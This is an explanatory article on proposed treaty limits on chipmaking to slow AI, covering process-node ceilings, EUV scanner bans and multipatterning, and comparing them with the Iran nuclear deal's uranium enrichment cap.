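# Process-node ceilings and bans on EUV lithography as treaty limits on chipmaking

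## What would a limit on chipmaking technology restrict, and who has proposed one?

A limit on chipmaking technology is a rule, agreed between states, on how advanced their chip factories may be. The purpose would be to slow or bound the development of artificial intelligence, which depends on very large numbers of specialised chips. Under most proposals for AI treaties, inspectors would count chips, track them or monitor what they compute. A limit on chipmaking technology would instead apply to the machines and methods that produce the chips. It could restrict factories to older generations of manufacturing technology or ban the most advanced chip-printing machines, and the ban could extend to methods that let a factory do without those machines. No such treaty exists, but several governments restrict exports of chipmaking machines, and since 2025 a few groups of researchers have drafted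 agreements that would cover chip factories.

### From wafer to server

An AI chip begins as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. In a factory called a fab, machines lay down thin films on the wafer, print patterns on them and etch material away. They repeat these steps layer after layer until the disc carries billions of transistors (tiny electrical switches) and the wiring that joins them. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) calls this the most precise manufacturing process that exists.

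Chipmakers print circuit patterns by lithography, in which a machine called a scanner projects light, shaped by a patterned plate, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Finer patterns fit more transistors, and so more computing power, into the same area of silicon. Leading fabs use two kinds of scanner. Immersion DUV scanners use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm), sent through a layer of water that sharpens the image. EUV scanners use extreme ultraviolet light at 13.5 nm and can print much finer detail in a single exposure. A fab without EUV can still make some very fine layers by multipatterning, which builds one layer with several exposures or with added deposition and etching steps. The Dutch company ASML accounts for all shipments of EUV scanners and 90 percent of shipments of immersion DUV scanners, according to the American Enterprise Institute's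 *The Lithography Loophole* (2026).

Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation, or process node, after a length, such as 28 nm, 7 nm or 5 nm. A smaller number means a newer generation, but it no longer matches the size of a transistor. The blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* notes that names such as 90 nm once did, while the transistors in the "2 nm" chips of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC measure closer to 45 nm. A treaty clause that read "nothing below 28 nm" would therefore depend on a label that companies choose for themselves, unless the drafters tied it to a physical feature. From here on, "mature node" means a node of 28 nm or larger.

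After the wafer leaves the fab, machines cut it into dies, the separate pieces of silicon that do the computing. A packaging plant then mounts one or more processor dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The finished packages go onto boards, which go into servers, and data centres install these servers by the thousand. The American Enterprise Institute identifies processor dies, memory and packaging as the three bottlenecks in China's production of AI chips, and judges the processor dies to be the hardest to replicate.

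Few companies do any of this at the leading edge. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processor dies for AI chips. They say that most AI chips are made on versions of TSMC's 5 nm node, which probably only two or three plants support, and that two or three companies dominate HBM. They add that China has its own emerging supply chain, which matters a good deal for any rule that relies on ASML's monopoly.

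### How many chips, or how advanced

A treaty can set a quantitative limit on chipmaking by capping the number of AI chips a state may make or the number of wafers its fabs may start each month. It can also set a qualitative limit, which caps how advanced those chips or the methods used to make them may be.

Suppose a treaty allows a state with a modern 5 nm fab to make 10,000 AI chips a month. The fab keeps its scanners, process recipes and experienced staff, and may well spend the rest of its time making phone processors. If the government leaves the treaty, managers can switch those lines to AI chips. Under a qualitative limit, the fab would lack the forbidden tools or practice in using them, and the government would have to acquire what was missing before it could make modern chips. But a purely qualitative limit lets the state make as many older chips as it can afford, and enough of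 them can provide a lot of computing power. A treaty could use both kinds of rule.

Three qualitative limits are worth comparing:

- **An EUV ban.** Fabs may not own or use EUV scanners. They keep immersion DUV and may push multipatterning as far as it will go. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, already makes 7 nm chips in this way.
- **An EUV ban plus a ban on advanced multipatterning.** Fabs also give up the more elaborate repeated-exposure methods, and keep single exposures and perhaps the simplest forms of double patterning, depending on where the drafters place the word "advanced".
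- **A ceiling at a mature node.** Fabs may make nothing more advanced than 28 nm, whatever equipment they own.

A ban on EUV lithography restricts the equipment a fab may use, while a process-node ceiling restricts the chips it may make. A state could therefore comply with a 28 nm ceiling and still keep machines that can make much more advanced chips, unless the treaty also covered the machines.

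### Breakout time and the reasons to limit factories

Breakout time is how long a state would need, after deciding to break or leave a treaty, to produce a stated quantity of the forbidden product. For chips, that quantity might be 100,000 H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing performance of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. A longer breakout time gives other states more time to notice and respond.

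Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation, instead use the same word to mean the time between the start of an attempt to create superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at every cognitive task) and its success. The two can differ, since a state that hides a large stock of chips may need years to restore a fab but still be able to start a forbidden training run at once.

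The argument for restricting chip manufacturing is that, as Scher and colleagues point out, AI chips typically last only a few years, whereas manufacturing capacity can produce chips for many years. They worry most about a country that joins the agreement, builds an AI chip supply chain with equipment it could buy because it was a member, and then withdraws. Other members could immediately stop selling it chips, but this would have little effect because the country could make its own.

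That reasoning seems to favour limits on existing fabs too, and the MIRI group considered going further but decided against it. They estimate that if states decommissioned both the existing chips and the chip supply chain, a country that wanted to defy the agreement might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. But they think inspectors can track chips and verify their use, and they do not find the longer breakout time clearly worth losing AI services that people could safely keep using. Someone who doubts that governments can verify what a rival's data centres are computing has a much stronger reason to want the factories limited.

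A limit on factories would also work slowly. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million existing frontier AI chips, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to an owning company. A node ceiling would leave all of them running. Its effect would grow only as those chips wore out and the chips it banned went unmade, so a treaty meant to act within a year or two would need separate rules for existing chips.

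### Early calls to slow chip progress

The idea of slowing AI through controls on chip factories (fabs) is older than the present AI industry. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern discussed it in *Slowing Moore's Law*, named after the long-running trend towards more transistors per chip. Gwern argued, largely from figures from around 2012, that regulating fabs globally was feasible, and credited an informal version of the idea to Berglas, who wrote between 2009 and 2012. Gwern was concerned about whole brain emulation, which means running a simulated human brain on a computer and would need enormous amounts of cheap computing.

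Gwern thought that either ending all research or eliminating the fabs would stop the trend. Without research, existing fabs would soon run out of ways to cut costs. Without fabs, the research would be useless because people could make each new chip only in tiny, very expensive batches. Fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing at the time, and a chart that Gwern reproduces shows 20 manufacturers at the old 130 nm node and five at 22/20 nm. Gwern argued that even if regulators drove the industry into smaller, scattered fabs, the loss of chipmaking's large economies of scale would raise prices and slow progress, as the regulators intended.

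The essay does not argue that anyone should do this, and Gwern notes that slower growth leads to deaths. Gwern also writes that the steadiness of Moore's law is weak evidence that the trend would survive an attack, because no government had seriously tried to stop it. Since then, the United States and its allies have tried to stop it in one country through export controls.

### What the treaty drafts say about fabs

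MIRI's draft is the most detailed. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid AI training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and gather every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. Under Article VI, inspectors would track AI chips from the fabrication of processor dies and HBM through testing, packaging and assembly. Wherever they could not, production would stop until they could. In the accompanying notes, Scher and colleagues suggest EUV scanners as one of the key inputs to monitor.

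The draft restricts sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips. Within the coalition, chip sales would be presumed approved. A sale of AI chip manufacturing equipment would first require an assessment of the risk that the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the coalition. The Executive Council would then have to approve the sale by consensus, and since its initial members are the United States and China, either country could in effect block it. Members would presume denial for sales of both chips and equipment to states outside the agreement.

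Article VI would also let the Executive Council cap total annual production of AI chips. The cap would allow for replacing ageing chips and for modest growth, while keeping any member from building up excess capacity for a breakout. If monitoring chips and preventing smuggling proved infeasible, the proposed fallback is a ban on all production of new AI chips. Inspectors would still have to visit fabs under such a ban, to confirm that the fabs had closed or were making only other kinds of chip.

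Article VIII of the draft, on research, comes closest to a qualitative limit. It lists advances in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips, and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, as restricted research. *Article VIII* on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, a version of the treaty published alongside the 2025 book of that name, lists the same two items. If officials applied the clause strictly, it would hold chipmaking at roughly its level on the day the agreement took effect. The clause would not stop a fab that already makes 5 nm or 3 nm chips from making them. It might not even freeze progress, because under both texts officials would forbid some restricted research and only monitor the rest.

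In a shorter MIRI paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider a total halt as a plan in its own right. Their "Chip Production Moratorium" would pause the production of new AI compute worldwide. They cite forecasts that the stock of AI-relevant compute will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, and infer that the hardware for dangerous AI may not exist yet. They claim that rival states could easily verify the pause for themselves because fabs are large, expensive and fragile. They rate the technology for verifying that a fab has shut down as highly ready, but the technology for inspecting a working fab as only medium. A node ceiling keeps fabs open, so it would depend on the less mature technology.

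*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) relies more on quotas. Governments would agree on ceilings for the output of high-performance AI chips, divide them among national manufacturers and enforce them through licences. The paper compares this to the annual quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled substances, and to OPEC's coordination of oil output. A chip would count as high-performance based on its computing density, memory bandwidth or score on a standard benchmark, not the node it was made on.

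For equipment, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose an international register of critical tools and materials, with declarations, transfer records and inspections. Their suggested list includes EUV scanners, measuring instruments, photomasks, process gases and the machines that stack HBM. It does not name immersion DUV scanners, although they leave the list open. A register only records who holds what, so a fab could go on using a registered EUV scanner.

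Other writers focus on ASML. *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, calls the company one of the most important potential choke points for AI governance and reports that its EUV machines have remote kill switches. *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports* (van Gerven, 2026) describes a newspaper article by Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten, who want ASML to sell its most advanced scanners only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely and under democratic control. Their main target is Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip venture. Their proposal would restrict who can buy the scanners but would not limit how advanced an approved buyer's chips could be.

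The blog post *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* is the most radical of these texts and comes closest to a rollback. It calls for an international commitment to get rid of advanced AI chips and the fabs that make them, with government buyouts for the companies. It argues that consumers would lose little besides AI if the world undid a decade of progress in AI hardware, since phones and laptops have not improved much lately. A commenter asked whether TSMC would have to close altogether and, if so, who would make the phones and laptops. The post does not specify a process node, a list of tools or any other way to decide which fabs must go and which may stay.

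### Has anyone proposed a node ceiling?

Apparently no treaty proposal explicitly sets a process-node ceiling. Neither the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues nor the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues forbids fabs to go beyond a stated node. Koopmanschap and Barten categorized the enforcement measures in eight proposals, including these two. Only these two include export controls on fab equipment or caps on chip production. Three of the other six include fab inspections. No category covers a limit on how advanced a fab may be. The comparison groups similar policies under broad headings, so it could have left out a passing remark about nodes in one of the other six, but it is unlikely to have left out a central provision.

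The drafters prefer rules about AI chips because such rules can leave the phone industry mostly unaffected. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, also on the book's website, acknowledges that fabs use some of the same infrastructure for AI chips and phone chips. The finished chips are easy to tell apart, however, because AI chips have large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, according to Scher and colleagues. A ceiling at 28 nm would stop the production of modern phone processors along with AI chips, and an EUV ban would affect many of those processors too. In return, a state would be assured that its rivals have no advanced production lines ready to convert to making AI chips, an assurance that a rule about AI chips alone cannot provide.

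## How far does the comparison with uranium enrichment caps hold?

The closest precedent for a node ceiling is the limit on uranium enrichment that Iran accepted in 2015. Iran kept its enrichment plants running but agreed to stay far below the concentration needed for a bomb, much as a fab under a 28 nm ceiling would keep running but not make modern chips. The comparison holds for the plants, the machines and the people who run them. It doesn't hold for the material, because slightly enriched uranium can be enriched further to bomb grade, while a chip made on an older process can't be turned into a modern one.

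### Enrichment and separative work

Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in reactors and bombs. Almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. To enrich uranium, a plant turns it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeds the gas into centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that partly separate the two isotopes. Each centrifuge produces one stream with a higher share of uranium-235 than the feed and a waste stream, called tails, with a lower share. Engineers link many centrifuges into a cascade to reach around 3 to 5 percent uranium-235 for power reactors and around 90 percent for bombs.

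They measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). As Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Separation Theory*, explain, the physicist Paul Dirac developed the idea behind the unit in 1941. He gave uranium of each concentration x a value per kilogram:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The separative work is the value of everything that comes out of the plant minus the value of what went in. For P kilograms of product, W of tails and F of feed:

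SWU = P·V(product) + W·V(tails) − F·V(feed)

Making 1 kg of 90 percent uranium from natural feed, with tails at 0.3 percent, takes about 193 SWU. All the uranium-235 has to end up in either the product or the tails, so the plant needs (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 218.2 kg of feed and discards 217.2 kg as tails. The values per kilogram are 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed, so the work is 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6. The result matches Barzashka and Oelrich's example, in which 27.8 kg of 90 percent uranium takes 5,360 SWU. That amount contains 25 kg of uranium-235, which international inspectors call a "significant quantity", a rough measure of the material for one bomb.

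The same calculation, again with tails at 0.3 percent, gives these figures for richer feed:

| Feed | Feed needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work still to do | Share of the 193 SWU already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 218 kg | 193 SWU | none |
| 3.67% | 26.6 kg | 69 SWU | 64% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 18.5 SWU | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 4.5 SWU | 98% |

Enriching uranium to 3.67 percent takes nearly two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90 percent, because the plant has to handle much more material in the early stages. By the time the uranium reaches 3.67 percent, the plant has discarded about 192 of the original 218 kg, nearly all of it uranium-238, and every later stage processes only what remains.

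A state in a hurry can also reduce the enrichment work needed for each bomb by using more uranium and leaving more uranium-235 in the waste. Barzashka and Oelrich consider a plant just large enough to fuel one big power reactor. In a year, it could make enough weapons material for 20 bombs from natural uranium, or for 52 from reactor fuel enriched to 3.3 percent. The second figure would rise to 85 if the operators left the waste at 1.2 percent uranium-235.

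### What made 3.67 percent a meaningful limit

A cap on concentration does little by itself when it permits two-thirds of the enrichment work. Much of the constraint in the 2015 deal between Iran and China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, came from its other limits. In the text published by the UN Security Council (2016), Iran undertook to keep enrichment at or below 3.67 percent for 15 years and to hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level over the same period. For 10 years, it would enrich at only one plant, Natanz, using no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1.

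The stockpile limit was too low for Iran to make a bomb's worth of material from the permitted stock alone, however fast its centrifuges ran. Uranium makes up about two-thirds of the weight of the gas, so 300 kg of the gas held some 203 kg of uranium and only 7.4 kg of uranium-235, well short of the 25 kg in a significant quantity.

The centrifuge limit determined how fast Iran could enrich uranium. If we assume, for illustration, that each IR-1 does 1 SWU a year, Iran would have needed about ten and a half months to make one significant quantity, starting with its full permitted stockpile and topping up with natural uranium. It would have needed four and a half months with an unlimited store of 3.67 percent uranium, and nine days with a store at 60 percent. These figures leave out the time to rearrange the cascades and assume tails at 0.3 percent throughout. A stockpile limit without a cap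 on concentration would also have been nearly useless, since the same 300 kg of gas at 60 percent would have held enough for almost five bombs.

To get under these limits, Iran eliminated 98 percent of its uranium stockpile and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of the total, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. But the surplus centrifuges went into storage in Iran, monitored by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* notes that Iran could also keep producing and storing unlimited amounts of natural uranium feed gas.

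### Which parts carry over to chips

| In the Iran deal | Nearest counterpart in chipmaking | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | Blank silicon wafers | Little: neither is the scarce input |
| 3.67% cap | Ceiling at 28 nm | Concentration is a physical quantity; a node name is a label |
| 300 kg stockpile limit | Limit on stored chips | Old chips cannot become new ones, but they still compute |
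| 5,060 centrifuges | Cap on scanners or wafer starts (wafers entering production) | A scanner's useful output depends heavily on the rest of the fab |
| Permitted centrifuge types | Ban on EUV scanners | EUV changes what a fab can print as well as how fast |
| Separative work | None | No formula gives the distance from one node to the next |

A node ceiling is safer than an enrichment cap in one respect, because a state that kept to it for ten years would not build up a stockpile it could process further into what the treaty bans. Uranium enriched to 3.67 percent is already partway to bomb material, but a fab cannot shrink the transistors and wiring on a finished 28 nm wafer. It has to start with a blank wafer to make 7 nm chips, so a stockpile of 28 nm chips would not help it make them sooner.

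The comparison is weaker in another respect. No quantity of 3.67 percent uranium will explode, so Iran could not have used its permitted stock in a bomb without enriching it further. Chips made on older, permitted process nodes can already compute, and a state can combine many of them to get more computing power. A treaty drafter might still want to limit the stock of permitted chips, but because of what they can already do rather than what they could be turned into.

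The comparison is closest at the level of the plant, where a node ceiling that leaves a fab's tools in place most resembles the 3.67 percent enrichment cap. Centrifuges that enrich uranium to 3.67 percent can go on to 90 percent if the operators feed the product back in. Similarly, a 28 nm fab could make chips at smaller nodes if it can use its immersion DUV scanners for multipatterning. In both cases the machines can already do what the rule forbids, so compliance depends on how the operators run them.

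An EUV ban looks more like the Iran nuclear deal's restrictions on centrifuge types. Iran could enrich uranium with the IR-1 but could only test more advanced models, such as the IR-6 and IR-8, in small numbers. The IR-1 can also enrich to 90 percent, but this takes more machines or more time. Similarly, SMIC has reached 7 nm without EUV. Such limits make the forbidden product slower or more expensive to make, but not impossible.

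A ban on advanced multipatterning resembles some little-known clauses of the Iran nuclear deal. Exposing one wafer repeatedly is like passing the same uranium through centrifuges repeatedly. The deal's drafters tried to make such reuse harder by fixing the arrangement of the cascades at Natanz. At a second plant, Fordow, where Iran was to stop enriching, they also required it to remove pipework that would have let idle cascades feed one another. This would be hard to copy in a chip treaty, because a scanner has no equivalent part that inspectors could remove to stop it from exposing the same wafer twice.

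Research is harder still to limit. When Iran tested its advanced centrifuges in cascades, it had to recombine the enriched and depleted streams through welded pipes, so that the tests left no enriched uranium. A chip treaty could likewise allow a research line but require the fab to destroy every test wafer. That would achieve much less, because the valuable results of the research are a working recipe and engineers who know how to use it.

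The Iran deal also had this weakness. The Bipartisan Policy Center warned that Iran could begin building and stockpiling IR-6 and IR-8 machines in year eight, which would give it a "surge capacity" once the initial limits ended. The deal's terms would have reduced this risk a little by requiring Iran to build the machines without rotors and store them under IAEA monitoring. But the limit of 5,060 centrifuges would have expired five years before the cap on concentration. A node ceiling would face the same problem if the rules on tools lapsed first.

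### What happened to Iran's cap after 2018

The cap failed before it was due to expire. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, under Donald Trump, and the agreement then began to break down, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*. The Biden administration tried from 2021 to bring both countries back into compliance, but Iran rejected a draft agreement in 2022. By late 2024, Iran could have enriched enough uranium for one weapon in two weeks or less, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*. It would probably still have needed several months to more than a year to build a warhead and fit it to a missile.

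In June 2025 Israel, joined by the United States, bombed Iran's enrichment plants in a 12-day war. The IAEA estimated that Iran then held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Enriching one bomb's worth of 60 percent uranium to weapons grade takes only about 126 separative work units (SWU).

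Inspectors have not been able to check that stock since. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Iran agreed in Cairo in September 2025 to some inspections, but stopped implementing the agreement after the UN reimposed sanctions later that month. A second war began on 28 February 2026. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

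The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that by 13 November 2026 the agency could not account for the 60 percent stock or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that the agency did not know the location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the 2025 bombing started. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

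The Iran nuclear deal is only one case, so it provides limited evidence, and it limited enrichment only in Iran. Iran accepted those limits in return for relief from sanctions, then lost much of that relief when the United States withdrew. A chip treaty between the United States and China would presumably restrict both. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, argue from the history of arms control that reciprocity, more than legal status, makes states comply. Mutual limits would give each side a reason to stay in the treaty, though if either side left, the other would also be free of its limits.

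The cap on Iran's enrichment failed while inspections were still working. Until June 2025 inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily, and the IAEA could state the size of the stock of 60 percent enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. Other governments saw Iran go far beyond the 3.67 percent limit but could not agree with it on how to return to that limit. A treaty on fabs could fail in the same way even with excellent inspections.

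Iran could also raise its enrichment level quickly because it had kept an enrichment industry. Grossi said after the 2025 strikes that a country with enough knowledge and technological capability can rebuild what it has lost. In October 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*, he said nothing indicated that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites. A fab held to 28 nm would keep its engineers in practice, but the time they would need to reach 7 nm has to be estimated separately, because it can't be calculated from enrichment formulas.

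The missing 440.9 kg of uranium is the part of the enrichment case with the weakest parallel in chipmaking. A small hidden plant could finish enriching that uranium, but nobody can turn a hidden stock of 28 nm wafers into more advanced chips. The nearest equivalent would be a hidden store of modern AI chips made before the treaty, which would need no further work.

### Is the nuclear analogy a mistake?

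Some critics reject any comparison between AI and nuclear technology. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. It argues that plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition and that no input to AI does. Computing power comes closest, but smugglers have moved banned chips into China, and Chinese companies may eventually replicate the technology that a few firms now dominate. More efficient algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

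Lamberth and Scharre, writing after the first American controls on AI chips in October 2022, argued that chips are physical objects that governments can control. They thought a somewhat leaky regime could still work because a violator would need very large numbers of chips, and a few thousand smuggled ones would not be enough for a frontier data centre. They did not claim that this would last, since they thought the feasibility of hardware controls depends heavily on whether chip fabrication stays concentrated. They too warned that better algorithms could undermine the controls, and they doubted that any regime could contain AI in general.

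The Iran deal restricted Iran's capacity to enrich uranium rather than its access to the mineral. Iran produced its own uranium ore concentrate, and the deal let it store natural uranium without limit. For chips, the corresponding capacity lies in fabs and scanners, and ASML's monopoly on EUV scanners is a tighter bottleneck than any in uranium enrichment. But the monopoly could end, and a treaty that relied on it would still need to work once a Chinese company shipped its own EUV scanner.

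Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, attack the method of counting and capping. A missile is a missile, but one AI model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a phishing campaign at noon, with nothing for an inspector to see. They regard computing time, trained models and engineering talent as unsuited to inspections or ceilings. They also expect China to cheat on any treaty while American law held American companies to it. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the section with the argument about models, from ideas that came up in a conversation with one of them.)

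The point about models is sound, but a limit on fabs would not require anyone to inspect a model. Dodge and Hochberg list lithography tools among the real chokepoints and want the United States and its allies to deny them to China unilaterally. This does not show that a treaty could cap the same tools, because an exporter can refuse to ship a scanner from its own territory, whereas a treaty partner has to confirm what is happening inside a rival's fab. Their charge that China would cheat applies fully to verifying what happens in fabs, but less to the export restrictions that could accompany a treaty.

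AI Frontiers also objects that the value of AI rises continuously, while a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not. This objection is more serious for a node ceiling in particular. Enrichment is also continuous, and the Iran deal's 20 percent threshold for highly enriched uranium is a convention. But negotiators can work backwards from a physical fact, the amount of material in a bomb. No one has established a comparable number of chips, so a ceiling at 28 nm would have to rest on a judgement about how much computing is too much.

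A 28 nm ceiling would also restrict more ordinary civilian use than the enrichment cap did. The reactor in Barzashka and Oelrich's example runs on 3.3 percent uranium, so a cap of 3.67 percent leaves room for ordinary nuclear power. Phones and laptops, however, use chips far more advanced than 28 nm. The Iran deal made an exception for one civilian need above its cap, a research reactor in Tehran that runs on fuel enriched to nearly 20 percent. Outside suppliers could provide the material in batches of about 5 kg, but only after inspectors had confirmed that Iran had turned the previous batch into fuel or reactor targets. A country under a 28 nm ceiling could in principle import phone processors on similar terms, but it would need millions of them, and a worldwide ceiling would leave no one to make them.

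## How do EUV and multipatterning determine what a fab can print?

A short formula gives the finest pattern a scanner can print in a single exposure. For immersion DUV, that limit falls between the 28 nm and 16 nm nodes, which is convenient for a treaty with a 28 nm ceiling. The limit is much less useful for an EUV ban, because multipatterning lets a fab place lines far closer together than a single exposure can. TSMC, for example, made 7 nm chips in volume in 2018 without EUV.

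### What one exposure can print

Engineers describe how fine a pattern is by its pitch, the distance from one line to the next identical line. Where lines and gaps are equally wide, each is half a pitch across. ASML's *Rayleigh criterion equation* gives the smallest feature a scanner can print, which in a dense row of lines is this half-pitch:

half-pitch = k1 × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect. A mask (the plate that carries the circuit pattern) spreads light over wider angles as its pattern gets finer, and optics that miss the outermost light cannot reproduce the detail. The number k1 covers everything else in the process, including how the light strikes the mask. Fabs can lower k1, partly with software that reshapes the mask to compensate for distortion, but not below 0.25 for a single exposure.

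An immersion DUV scanner uses 193 nm light and has a numerical aperture (NA) of 1.35, so λ / NA is 143 nm. At the minimum k1 of 0.25, the half-pitch is 35.7 nm and the pitch is 71.5 nm. Pitches used in production are slightly larger. According to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm*, the tightest lines that TSMC prints with one exposure in its first 7 nm process have a pitch of 76 nm, which implies a k1 of about 0.27. For EUV, ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives a resolution of 13 nm for the standard scanners and 8 nm for the newer high-NA ones.

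| Scanner | λ / NA | Pitch at k1 = 0.25 | Pitch in practice | k1 in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 / 1.35 = 143 nm | 71.5 nm | 76 nm | 0.27 |
| EUV | 13.5 / 0.33 = 40.9 nm | 20.5 nm | 26 nm | 0.32 |
| High-aperture EUV | 13.5 / 0.55 = 24.5 nm | 12.3 nm | 16 nm | 0.33 |

EUV's wavelength is 14 times shorter than that of immersion lithography, but its practical pitch is only about three times finer. This is because water helps give an immersion scanner's lenses about four times the numerical aperture of a standard EUV scanner's mirrors, and because fabs run EUV further from its k1 floor.

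The formula covers only the optics. EUV light also knocks electrons loose in the light-sensitive coating, and these blur the pattern. *Application-Specific Lithography* (Chen, 2024) estimates that with a typical coating the blur can keep the effective minimum pitch at 40 to 50 nm. But Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* reports a line pitch of 28 nm in TSMC's 5 nm process, which uses EUV. Either Chen's estimate is too pessimistic for TSMC's production lines, or TSMC combines several exposures on those layers. Fabs with EUV do use multipatterning. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that TSMC plans to rely on it with standard EUV scanners at its coming A16 and A14 nodes.

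### Printing lines closer together

A fab can get round the single-exposure limit by combining exposures, or by using the printed lines as a mould for finer ones.

Suppose a fab with immersion scanners wants metal lines at a pitch of 40 nm. In litho-etch-litho-etch, designers split the lines between two masks, odd-numbered lines on one and even-numbered lines on the other, so that each mask has a printable pitch of 80 nm. The fab exposes the first mask and etches its lines into a hard film on the wafer. It then coats the wafer again, exposes the second mask with a shift of 40 nm and etches the remaining lines into the same film. This halves the single-mask pitch but requires one more mask, exposure and etch. A third round would divide the single-mask pitch by three.

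The result depends on how well the second exposure lines up with the first. Siemens' *Multi-patterning options for 5nm and below* calls self-aligned methods a necessity at the most advanced nodes because of this problem. Self-aligned double patterning gets two lines from each printed line without a second exposure. Semiconductor Digest describes the principle, which for the same 40 nm pitch works like this:

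1. The fab prints lines at a pitch of 80 nm, either in the light-sensitive coating or in a temporary material beneath it. Engineers call these lines mandrels.
2. It deposits a thin, even film over the wafer, which covers the tops of the mandrels, their sides and the gaps between them.
3. It etches straight down until the film survives only on the sides of the mandrels. The surviving strips are the spacers.
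4. It removes the mandrels. Two spacers now stand where each mandrel stood, at a pitch of 40 nm.
5. It uses the spacers as a template to etch the layer below.

The width of the mandrels and the thickness of the film now set the distance between the lines, and fabs can control both very tightly. But the film runs around each mandrel, so every pair of spacers forms a closed loop. Circuits need wires that stop at particular places, so the fab has to print one or more cut masks, which mark where to break the lines.

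Chen describes a version with two cut masks. Alternate lines are made of different materials, and each cut uses an etch that removes only one of them, so a cut that overlaps a neighbouring line leaves it intact. Each cut mask then only has to print twice the final pitch. The layer takes three masks, one for the lines and two for the cuts. Chen puts the limit of double patterning with DUV at a final pitch of 38 nm, where each cut mask prints a pitch of 76 nm, within reach of a single immersion exposure.

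Self-aligned quadruple patterning repeats the procedure, using the first set of spacers as mandrels for a second set. *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes a process that started from a single immersion exposure with a pitch of 90 nm. Silicon dioxide spacers were deposited and etched with a fluorine-based plasma, and an oxygen plasma removed the mandrels. After the wafer was cleaned, a second set of spacers was deposited and etched, a chlorine-based plasma removed the second mandrels, and the pattern was etched into the silicon. The process produced four lines for each original one, at an average pitch of 22.5 nm, and the spacing was uneven by only about half a nanometre on average.

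That pitch is finer than the 26 nm of a single EUV exposure. These were preliminary results on plain parallel ridges, but they show that the light's wavelength doesn't set a firm limit on how densely a fab can pack lines.

| Method | Finest pitch from a 76 nm exposure | Exposures for the lines | Added work | Cut masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single exposure | 76 nm | 1 | None | Usually none |
| Litho-etch-litho-etch | 38 nm | 2 | A second coating and etch | Sometimes |
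| Self-aligned double patterning | 38 nm | 1 | One film, a spacer etch, mandrel removal | Two in Chen's version |
| Self-aligned quadruple patterning | 19 nm | 1 | Two films, two spacer etches, two mandrel removals | Two or more |

As lines get closer together, their cuts have to be spread over more masks, because each cut mask is still subject to the 76 nm limit. SemiWiki describes one technique that uses three masks to make cuts that would otherwise need one.

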